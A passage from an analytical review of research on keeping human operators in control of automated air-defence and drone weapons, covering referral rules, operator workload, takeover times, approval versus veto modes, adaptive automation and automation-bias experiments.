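The operator in this model never sees the software's assessment and infers nothing from the referral. Kaza and colleagues justify this by the operator's limited time. The model therefore leaves out automation bias, although most real displays show the machine's classification. It also assumes that the software's evidence and the operator's evidence are independent given the contact's true identity. If the same decoy fools both, referring the case will help much less than the index indicates.

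### The radar experiments

To use the rule, a designer needs the operator's hit and false-alarm rates at each task load. Kaza and colleagues measured these by having volunteers classify moving dots on a simulated radar screen. Clicking a dot showed details such as its speed, altitude, origin and electronic emissions, and the volunteers followed a printed decision tree to label it hostile or non-hostile. Someone who followed the tree correctly would correctly label 87% of the hostile contacts and raise false alarms on 4.6% of the others.

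The first experiment had 24 two-minute rounds, each with 6, 9, 12 or 15 contacts. The researchers recruited 28 people and kept the data from 18, because the other ten had finished fewer than 55% of their cases. The estimates of load's effect therefore leave out the people who coped worst with it, so the true decline is probably steeper, at least for untrained people.

At the end of each round, the system labeled any unfinished cases at random, with roughly even odds of either label. A simple model assumes that an operator takes 12 seconds per case, and so finishes ten in two minutes, and that the rest are labeled at random with even odds. Its estimates were within 0.1 of the measured rates, which is a loose standard when the false-alarm rate being estimated starts at 0.046.

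On this account, the volunteers' accuracy fell mainly because they ran out of time. The experiment provides little evidence about whether hurried people judge each case less carefully. The volunteers also rested between rounds to prevent fatigue.

The second experiment compared the referral rule with a "blind" policy. The researchers recruited 15 people, 14 of whom were valid participants. Each participant worked through 12 batches of 30 contacts under both policies, for a total of 24 rounds in random order. The software's decision tree was cruder than the operators' and had a hit rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 18%. The software referred seven randomly chosen contacts per round under the blind policy. When it used the referral rule, it chose contacts by index, and the number varied but rarely exceeded nine.

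The referral rule had a lower average cost than random selection, and the difference was too consistent to be chance (paired t-test, t = 25.61, 13 degrees of freedom). In separate simulations, the rule cut costs by at least 15%. These results support the claim that choosing cases on the evidence works better than choosing them at random. But random selection is a weak baseline, and no armed force would design a battery that way. A harder test would have compared the rule with a fixed threshold, or with referring the cases nearest to 0.4.

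In their simulations, Kaza and colleagues also tried a policy that kept the number of referrals constant but still chose them by index, and it did almost as well as the full rule. This may be a more useful result for designers, because it means operators could have a predictable workload with little loss of accuracy, at least when the batches are fairly similar.

### A worked example

The simple model can be used to calculate what a referral or an extra check is worth. The figures below are calculated from the researchers' costs and decision-tree accuracy, assuming 12 seconds per case and two-minute rounds.

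For a contact with a 0.4 chance of being hostile, the expected loss is 4.8 if the software decides. If an operator with ten or fewer cases decides, it is 8 × 0.6 × 0.046 for a false alarm plus 12 × 0.4 × 0.13 for a miss, or about 0.84. Referring the case therefore reduces the expected loss by about 3.96. For a contact with a 0.05 chance of being hostile, the expected loss is 0.6 if the software decides and about 0.43 if the operator does, a reduction of only 0.17.

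With 15 cases, the operator finishes ten and the other five are decided at random. The hit rate drops to about 75% and the false-alarm rate rises to about 20%. The saving falls to 2.64 for the doubtful contact and becomes a loss of 1.05 for the nearly harmless one.

| Chance that the contact is hostile | Saving from referral, 10 cases or fewer | Saving from referral, 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
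| 0.05 | 0.17 | −1.05 |

At ten cases or fewer, referring a contact to the operator is worthwhile if its chance of being hostile is between about 3% and 83%. At 15 cases, the range shrinks to roughly 15% to 68%. The overloaded operator now does worse than the software on both hits and false alarms. Referring the most doubtful contacts is still worthwhile, because the operator's look adds evidence that the software did not have.

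Now suppose a new procedure adds a three-second check, such as confirming a code or typing a reason, to every case. Each case then takes 15 seconds instead of 12, so an operator with ten cases finishes only eight.

| Ten cases in two minutes | Cases finished | False alarms | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra check | 10 | 4.6% | 87% |
| Extra check, unfinished cases settled at random | 8 | 13.7% | 80% |
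| Extra check, unfinished cases default to holding fire | 8 | 3.7% | 70% |

Random settlement nearly triples the false alarms. The last row is more realistic, because nobody would build a weapon that decides at random. In that row, the harm comes from missed attacks rather than wrongful ones, and false alarms fall slightly, but only because the weapon fires less often. Evaluators who counted only wrongful attacks would conclude that the check had improved safety.

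This illustration is biased against the check because it assumes that the check catches no errors. A real check might prevent some, but it is worth the three seconds it takes only if it prevents enough of them.

If each of the ten contacts has a 0.4 chance of being hostile, the check can't reduce the total expected loss. Without the check, that loss is about 8.4. With it, the two unfinished cases alone add up to 9.6, whichever way they default, so the total would be higher even if the other eight decisions were perfect.

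The result is very different if two of the ten are nearly harmless contacts, at 0.05, and the software puts them last and holds fire on them by default. Leaving those two unfinished raises the expected loss by only about 0.34. The check would make up for this if it reduced the expected loss from errors on the other eight by about 5%, which a modestly useful check could plausibly do. An operator with only seven cases has about five spare seconds for each, so a three-second check would leave none of them unfinished.

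Whether a check is justified therefore depends mostly on what other work it displaces. A three-second check may displace nothing, a little, or too much to justify, depending on how busy the operator is and which cases are left at the end. A protocol that lists the required checks but doesn't set the order of cases or the maximum task load omits most of what determines whether those checks are justified.

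### Accuracy that changes over a shift

Kaza and colleagues let the operator's accuracy depend on the number of cases in one round. Accuracy may also change over hours, and two recent papers account for this in "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning in which software learns both to classify cases and to decide which to leave to an expert.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a person becomes more reliable over the first few cases and then less reliable as they tire. Their software takes into account that each case it sends to the person now makes that person less reliable later. It may handle an easy case itself, even when the expert is fresh, to save the expert for a hard one. In tests on image datasets, this was more accurate than earlier methods when people decided the same share of cases.

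In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe software that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and adjusts its referrals accordingly, without assuming any particular fatigue curve. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared about 83% of healthy cases early in the morning but only about 72% by late morning. A drop that large would matter at least as much as many differences between displays.

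Both papers simulate the human experts, so neither tests whether the method helps real people. The approach of Mou and colleagues is also harder to use in war, because the software can learn from the expert's record only if somebody later establishes which answers were right. A hospital can often do that with a biopsy or a follow-up scan, but it may take weeks to find out what a destroyed vehicle was, if anyone ever does.

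When the operator tires, both methods send more cases to the machine. This may well reduce errors in sorting images, but in a weapon it gradually transfers control from a person to a machine without anyone deciding on it at the time. A commander could authorise the shift in advance, within limits, or could treat falling accuracy as a reason to bring in a rested operator.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

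In all of these models, an error counts the same whether a person or a machine made it. Douer and Meyer, at Tel Aviv University, have tried to measure the human contribution directly. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duty an organisation assigns to someone, from causal responsibility, that person's actual influence on what happens. An operator can have full role responsibility while having very little influence on the outcome.

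Their measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. For a weapon that classifies targets and leaves the final choice to an operator, the human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon attacks, and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether an attack will happen, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains given the machine's classification. The human share is 0 if the classification fully predicts whether the weapon attacks, and 1 if it doesn't help predict this at all.

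Suppose a machine marks half of all contacts as hostile, and the operator accepts its label 90% of the time, whether that label is hostile or not. The human share is then about 0.47. If the operator accepts the label 99% of the time, the share drops to 0.08.

Douer and Meyer calculated the human share for operators who make the best possible use of the machine's advice. The share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. This is because an operator with a much better machine should nearly always follow its advice. An operator whose accuracy suffers under a heavy load should also rely on the machine more, so overload can shrink the human share even if the official procedure stays the same.

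They conclude that merely keeping a person in the loop does not give that person a meaningful role. The calculation supports this, but it assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. It also ignores time, so approval mode and veto mode can have the same human share. In the model, the operator always makes a choice, and the modes differ only in whether a given choice takes a button press. In the command post, the operator may run out of time before choosing, and the mode then determines whether the battery fires.

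Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions in two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with help from systems of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the participants' measured influence and with how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little and had more influence over the outcome than was good for accuracy.

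That exception shows why a high score is not a sensible target in itself. ResQu measures how far outcomes depend on something other than the machine, which can be judgement or noise. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score the maximum of 1, while one who examined every contact carefully and happened to agree with the machine each time would score 0, the same as a colleague who pressed "approve" without looking. The measure is probably most useful as a warning at the design stage. If even an ideal operator would have almost no influence on the result, it is hard to defend giving a real one formal responsibility for it.

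### When a person must decide every attack

One objection to cost models is that they leave out accountability. A commander might accept a slightly higher error rate in exchange for knowing that an identified person had decided on each attack, and in the ICRC's view the law never allows a machine to make the legal judgements. A cost model could include accountability as a bonus for every human decision, but once the operator was busy enough, the cost of asking would outweigh the bonus and the software would again attack without asking.

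A fixed constraint avoids that. Users of Electric Elves asked for something similar, and Scerri and colleagues let them forbid Friday to act alone in situations they specified. The software then looked for the best remaining strategy, and many remained even with ten constraints in force. Zhang and colleagues likewise set lower and upper limits on the share of cases handled by people. But for weapons, a minimum share is a poor guarantee of accountability because the software could meet it by referring harmless contacts to the operator, so the constraint has to apply to the decision to attack.

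An invented two-minute round, with the same costs and accuracy as before, shows the effect of such a rule. The software gives six contacts a 0.95 chance of being hostile and six a 0.35 chance, and is sure the rest are harmless. Under the referral rule, it attacks the first six itself and sends the six doubtful ones to the operator. If a person must decide every case marked hostile, the operator has to take the first six and has time for only four of the doubtful ones. The software treats the other two as harmless.

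| Expected result per round | Referral rule | Person decides every case marked hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for the operator | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless contacts attacked | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Hostile contacts missed | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| Total cost | 7.1 | 20.5 |

The requirement prevents about seven in ten of the wrongful attacks but multiplies the misses by six. Some of those misses occur because even an unhurried operator following the decision tree rejects 13% of hostile contacts. The rest are doubtful contacts that the operator no longer has time to review.

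Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on the weights. With a wrongful attack weighted at 8 and a miss at 12, it nearly triples the total penalty. It would break even if a wrongful attack were weighted at about 47, roughly four times as much as a miss. Many people would put the ratio far higher for an airliner mistaken for a cheap drone, and human review would then reduce the total penalty even without counting its value for accountability. They might not do so for a missile heading towards a crowded barracks. Part of the dispute about accountability is about how to set these weights, which the experimenters' choice of 8 and 12 does not settle.

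Changing the weights does not give the operator more time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time each one takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. Suppose 30 contacts appear in a round and 40% are hostile. Software with the hit and false-alarm rates from the radar experiment would mark about 13 as hostile. Reviewing them at 12 seconds each would take 156 seconds, but one operator has 120.

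When demand stays above that limit, the paper argues, oversight becomes nominal. It cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Patent examination is very different from air defence, but the direction of the error is worrying because the equivalent of granting a patent here is approving an attack. A rule that a person must decide every attack therefore also requires either a cap on how many cases one operator can receive or a way to bring in more operators before the limit is reached.

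## Experiments on workload and on taking back control

The formal models take as inputs a cap on the number of cases an operator handles and a time limit for answering a referral. Most of the public evidence for these two numbers comes from simulators, in which students, young officers and ordinary drivers supervised virtual vehicles for an hour or two.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

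Automated-driving research has the most data on taking back control, because carmakers have to decide how early a car should warn its driver. Researchers usually measure take-over time, the time from the warning to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

A driver who has taken back the wheel may still not know what is on the road. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, between 1 and 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at clip lengths somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their speed estimates, which they would need to predict what came next, were still improving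 at 20 seconds.

Drivers can take even longer to steady the car. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but not better, braking more and checking their mirrors less.

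Average times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

The takeover times measured in driving experiments do not transfer well to weapons. Drivers see the road directly, have years of experience with similar scenes, and mainly have to control the car's movement. An air-defence operator reads symbols on a display. The radar may show speed as a number, which would save some time, but the operator still has to judge from incomplete evidence what an object is, for example whether a silent track is a missile.

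The gap between acting and understanding does carry over to the command post. If its designers timed only how fast operators press "take", they might measure three seconds and conclude that the operator was in control. After three seconds the operator probably knows little more than that a track needs an answer. For robot vehicles, Scholtz's *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* likewise counts the time to gain situation awareness separately from the time to intervene.

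*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) reports results from a military simulation, a setting closer to a command post. In it, 25 students, most of them in military training, each took charge of protecting a convoy. They commanded three drones through simulated operators and could stop the convoy, change its route or call for more surveillance. Twice in each run, the experimenters took the commander away to do a map exercise, then brought them back to a situation that needed a decision.

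The median time to the first decision was 4 to 5 seconds when only one course of action was possible, and 7 to 11 seconds when there were several options and one was best. In the runs without a decision aid, the middle half of the times for these more complex decisions spanned 16 seconds, so at least a quarter of the decisions took 16 seconds or more. The invented operator in the command post had 15 seconds to notice, read and decide. That looks reasonable for a typical person, but the slowest quarter would be using time set aside for checking. These figures don't measure whether people decided well.

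Fewer experiments have studied transfers between people. A NATO research group called the migration of control one of the most complex and risky phases of operating uncrewed vehicles (Draper, Reising and Taylor, 2006, *Two Chapters of Technical Report*). The group wanted the person gaining control to have at least as much situation awareness as the person giving it up, and ideally to be able to predict what would happen next before taking over. It also wanted crews to agree the procedure during mission planning and follow a tested checklist. This advice is expert judgement rather than measurement, and it suits a shift change much better than a referral, because an operator cannot insist on fully understanding the situation before accepting a track that will be out of reach in 30 seconds.

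### Approval and veto compared

In the early 2000s, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated aircraft under different degrees of automation. According to Van Dijk and De Reus's summary, approval mode produced better performance scores and situation awareness ratings than veto mode.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Their 12 participants, nine of them in officer training or serving in the US Air Force, each supervised four simulated strike drones in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 changes of plan and the other had 13. Each person used one of four displays:

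- a table of times and targets
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended ways to spread out the work
- a timeline with veto mode, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to stop them

With the first three displays, the operator gave every order to arm and fire. In the busier session, people with veto mode scored higher than people with the recommendations (p = 0.032, where below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a real difference), but not reliably higher than people with the plain table or timeline. In the quieter session, there was no reliable difference.

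None of the four displays had an approval mode, so this result is not evidence against it. The third display recommended postponing deadlines but never proposed a shot for the operator to accept. Mitchell and colleagues left out the level of automation that corresponds to approval because they thought it too similar to veto mode. The comparison between approval and veto matters most to anyone designing a weapon, and of these two experiments only the one by Ruff and colleagues made it.

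The drones spent less time waiting for the operator's attention under veto mode than under any other display, although two of the three comparisons only approached significance. This is unsurprising, since drones in veto mode didn't have to wait for anyone to press "fire".

The evidence that veto mode is linked to more strikes on friendly targets is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Only eight wrongful strikes occurred in the whole experiment, and the difference between displays was not statistically significant (p = 0.878). People using the plain table, who fired everything by hand, also appeared to make more of these errors than people using the two middle displays. With three people per display, one careless participant could have produced the pattern.

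Tempo had a clearer effect. In every wrongful strike, headquarters had already withdrawn the target in a red message that came with a sound. Operators made this mistake seven times in a nominal 36 opportunities (three per person) in the busier session, or about one in five, and once in a nominal 24 in the quieter session. The true number of opportunities varied from person to person. The legal duty to cancel an attack depends on somebody noticing this kind of message. In veto mode, a wrongful strike went ahead if the operator simply missed the message, whereas with the manual displays the operator also had to order the strike.

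Veto mode did not make the work feel easier, either. Workload ratings on a version of the NASA-TLX questionnaire rose with tempo but did not differ between displays (p = 0.779). The researchers also measured spare capacity by timing answers to questions in a chat window. People in veto mode had no more spare capacity than people who used the table and fired everything themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who no longer carried out the attacks had to work harder to keep track of them. The experiment had too few participants to settle this, but the NATO group similarly held that supervising automation can demand more mental effort than controlling a vehicle by hand.

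### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The standard estimate starts with two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate well without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends on it. If the operator moves from one vehicle to the next without a pause, the number of vehicles they can handle is:

N = NT / IT + 1

A drone that can manage alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention gives N = 10. In practice some drones will wait because the operator is busy with another one, and some will wait because the operator has not noticed that they need anything. Adding both delays gives:

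N = NT / (IT + WQ + WSA) + 1

WQ is the wait in the queue and WSA is the wait caused by lost situation awareness. If these are 5 and 15 seconds, the same operator can handle four drones instead of ten. These times are invented, but the size of the drop is realistic. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) found that including waiting times reduced the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67%. Even in veto mode, which should remove most of the other delays, lost situation awareness alone reduced the predicted number by 36%.

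In the four-drone experiment, drones waited mostly because operators had lost situation awareness and did not notice them. This accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. Operators with more of this unnoticed waiting time scored much lower (a correlation of −0.89), partly because a missed target both lost points and added 30 seconds to the waiting time. The researchers also tried to measure situation awareness separately by asking questions during the session, but they dropped the questions because the answers disagreed with an observer-based scale. The scale they kept relied partly on the same waiting times and missed targets. The finding that operators often failed to notice a waiting drone is still sound, but the experiment does not reliably show how strongly this was linked to performance.

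A limit on referrals based only on the seconds spent on each case will therefore be too high. In the radar referral experiments, volunteers had a single task and a screen full of cases to work through, so a case was unlikely to wait unnoticed while they did something else. A real operator has other work to do and may not notice a case right away.

Operators can perform worse when they have too few vehicles to monitor. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated automated cars in a model of suburban Coventry. Their only job was to spot cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator. Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. People could cope with brief surges to nine. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage, misread situations and hand over control unnecessarily.

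That last result matters for an air-defence crew because an unnecessary handover takes up someone else's time. A lightly loaded operator who refers every doubtful track to the commander may overload the commander. The experiment also suggests having one person watch and another decide, provided the second can answer before the deadline.

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can control range from two to about 12, although Cummings and colleagues report a limit of about 16 aircraft for air traffic controllers, close to the limit for cruise missiles. But in 2021, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground robots in the final field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that their estimate of the commander's workload, based on signals such as heart rate, posture and speech, often rose above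 their overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. The commander still completed the missions.

The commander could handle so many robots because the orders went to groups, the robots worked out the details, and nobody was verifying a hundred targets. A few minutes of overload may be tolerable when robots are searching buildings, but an entire missile raid could happen in that time. The number of vehicles is also a poor measure of workload for weapons crews, because a crew watching 40 quiet tracks may have less to do than a crew that gets three referrals in the same minute. A limit on decisions per minute would be more useful.

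### Automation that steps in at a peak

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the machine does to suit the situation. Cummings and colleagues list several possible triggers: an event such as the start of an attack, a model that predicts when the operator will struggle, a drop in the operator's performance, or physiological signals. The aim is to relieve the operator during a raid without leaving them idle the rest of the time.

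The best-known military experiment used performance as the trigger. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 adults aged 18 to 28 ran five-minute reconnaissance missions. Each participant identified targets found by a drone, guided a ground robot around obstacles, listened for a radio call sign and answered questions about the situation. They also pressed a key whenever they noticed a unit move on the map, which served as a measure of awareness.

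Every participant worked under three conditions, one of which had no automation. In the fixed condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The table gives results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated from 0 to 100 after each mission.

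| Measure | No automation | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Help with identifying targets clearly freed attention for other work, and all the differences from the condition without automation were significant. Adaptive automation also gave better results than fixed automation on map changes and workload, though not on the situation questions. Parasuraman and colleagues take this as evidence that giving help only when a person needs it works better.

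The design does not support that second conclusion. When the load was high, every participant in the adaptive condition fell below the threshold, so the software took over for all of them. When the load was lower, it stayed off for three people in the first round and one in the second. In the other 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants got the same help at the same time as in the fixed condition. The statistical results did not change when the researchers excluded the participants who had not received help. Something other than well-judged timing must explain most of the gap, and the published account does not identify it.

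The software took over target identification, which in a weapon system is the task a commander would least want to give up without a deliberate decision. Participants were told to monitor its results, but the researchers did not report how accurate it was or whether anyone caught its mistakes. The software also stayed on until the mission ended, so the experiment provides no evidence about how to hand the task back.

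An overloaded person may not notice that authority has moved. Parasuraman and colleagues announced the change by loudspeaker and on the screen, but did not test whether people had taken it in. In a preliminary experiment, 16 other participants noticed 35% of map changes when nothing else on the screen was flashing, but only 13% when the change coincided with a flashing request from the ground robot. On a busy air-defence display, where many things flash, an operator could also miss a message that the battery has switched from approval to veto mode. They may then believe that the battery will hold fire unless they approve an attack, when it will actually attack unless they veto it.

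Physiological triggers can react before performance drops, but they are sometimes wrong. Cummings and colleagues cite a laboratory system by Wilson and Russell that used 43 physiological measures to classify an operator's state with more than 85% accuracy. Suppose an operator is overloaded for 5% of a shift, and the system is right 85% of the time whether or not they are overloaded. In 1,000 readings, it would correctly detect 42 or 43 of the 50 overloaded moments and falsely signal overload in about 142 of the other 950. Because overload is rare in this example, more than three-quarters of the signals would be false. If each signal transferred control to the weapon, most transfers would happen when the operator was coping.

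Designers can require several signals in a row before anything changes, which reduces false alarms but delays help at the start of a sudden raid. They can also raise the threshold, but then the system misses more overloaded operators. No setting eliminates both false alarms and misses, and the consequences of each are different for a weapon than for an office assistant.

Jei and colleagues tested a gentler response, which tried to redirect the convoy commander's attention without transferring any authority. An eye tracker followed where the commander was looking. If the commander had not looked at an important change within three seconds, the display added a message, a change of colour or a flashing box.

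Scores out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. They were higher with the aid (F = 7.19, p = 0.013), but only among people who did the run without the aid first. People who started with the aid scored about the same on both runs (p = 0.770). Practice would produce this pattern by adding to the aid's benefit in the first group, who had the aid on their second run, and cancelling it in the other group. If practice helped both groups equally, averaging them removes its effect and leaves a real benefit from the aid. But the data would fit just as well if the aid helps only people who already know the task. A trial that gave each person just one condition would help to separate these explanations.

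The aid did not significantly speed up decisions after an interruption. In interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues, which Jei and colleagues regard as a sign that the system was unobtrusive. Cues that go unnoticed may be fine for hinting where to look, but they would be unacceptable for telling the operator that the machine now has permission to fire.

The tracker also could not be calibrated properly for two of the 25 participants, and it covered only one of the four displays. If a similar system controlled authority over a weapon, it would need a rule for operators whose eyes it cannot track or who are looking at another screen for a good reason.

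Even advice can add to the load. In the four-drone experiment, the display that warned of busy periods was supposed to prevent overload, and its users did worst in the busier session. They could ask headquarters to postpone an attack, and the chance of approval depended on how many seconds ahead they asked:

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

This gives about 13% for a request one minute ahead, 49% at five minutes and 86% at fifteen. Participants knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but not the formula. Many kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited for orders, and they tried to tidy up the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. The warnings were accurate enough, but they added to the work of people who were already busy.

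A cue or a reordered list is therefore a safer first response to overload than a transfer of authority, as long as it does not add to the operator's work. Bringing in a second operator is safer still, if one is available and already knows the situation. Automatic transfer is easiest to defend when a commander has authorised it beforehand for a narrow class of targets, and when the trigger is something observable, such as the number of incoming missiles, rather than an estimate of the operator's mental state.

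### Volunteers and crews under fire

Participants in the four-drone experiment had 90 to 120 minutes of training, and the convoy commanders had 45 to 60. Professional crews, who train for months, probably read their displays faster and know which checks to do first, so some of the delays and errors in these experiments are probably larger than theirs would be.

Other differences suggest that real crews could be slower than the people in these experiments. Experimenters have to stage events to have something to measure, so the drone supervisors got a new problem about every three minutes. The convoy commanders knew that each interruption would end with a return to the mission. A battery crew may wait weeks for one real decision, which may come at four in the morning after dozens of false alarms. Simulator results therefore don't set a lower or upper limit on how long a real crew would take.

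The stakes also differ. Participants in the four-drone experiment earned $10 an hour, with a $50 prize for the best performer, and lost points for striking the wrong target. Nobody knows how well their behaviour predicts that of an operator who may be about to kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, or who will die if the track is a missile and they hold fire. Fear might sharpen attention, narrow it to a single track, or make people quicker to approve an attack. Ethics committees will not allow an experiment that tests this by putting lives at risk.

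Flight trials with professional pilots could answer some of this, but public accounts of them include little about the pilots. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 drone over Nevada from a tablet in the cockpit. The companies involved publicised the radio links and the tablet, but not the pilot's workload, response times or mistakes. The flight showed that a pilot could pass commands to the drone, but not that the pilot could judge an attack while flying a fighter.

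Comparisons between displays are likely to apply to real crews better than the times themselves. If a layout hides a withdrawn target from rested volunteers, a tired crew will probably miss it too. To get more realistic times, armed forces could test serving crews in existing training simulators, over full shifts with only one or two unannounced referrals during hours of routine work. For each referral, the testers would need to record when the operator first pressed a button and when the operator could explain what the track was doing and why.

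## Experiments on whether people check what they approve

To test whether operators weigh the evidence or only follow the machine's recommendation, experimenters can deliberately make the advice wrong and count how many people notice. A prompt answer and a complete log do not show which of the two an operator did.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the screen labels a damaged aircraft a missile and the operator fires. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 may be an example. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the battery's software labels a real missile as friendly, the operator may never look at it, and extra checks on the cases the software refers to the operator will not help.

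The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting correct advice. Anything that makes people more suspicious of bad advice may also make them more suspicious of good advice, so a test of a new check has to include cases where the machine is correct.

### Ten aircraft, before and after advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or entirely hidden.

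In each round, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or change it. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In a control condition, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was not always a mistake, because half of the advice was right.

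People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. But the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of what looks like automation bias in this sample may be a sensible response to not knowing the answer.

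In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets had scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all advisers | 6.5% | 11.6% |
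| Adviser described as AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser described as human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Adviser described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The paper's descriptive tables show overall switching rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the earlier figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

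Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine, while the public did not respond reliably to either. Armed forces would want their officers to use such information as the cadets did, but in this experiment advisers were right half the time regardless of the testing label. If a manufacturer exaggerates its testing, the people who take its claims seriously may be the easiest to mislead.

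The last row of the table understates the problem because its percentages appear to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that in rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice score, age, sex and views of AI. The gap between the groups is therefore real in these data, but even these higher figures include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change.

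They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the same rounds. The cadets' figure is hard to accept, because it means they rejected advice 229 times in about 258 rounds where the AI was right. If they did about as well as in practice, they would have started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of those rounds. The count probably includes cadets who had agreed with the AI from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can infer whether the person relied on it. The West Point data therefore don't show whether military training leads people to reject good advice.

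Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' better results. The cadets did know more about AI and were more sceptical of its accuracy. But neither AI background nor attitudes predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public. Part of the difference may also come from timing, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar.

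None of the participants had a second task or had been awake all night. They also could not make an error of omission, because the survey let them revise an answer only after they received advice. Everyone had to judge before seeing the advice, which is one of the remedies that other researchers have tested.

### Simulated drone strikes

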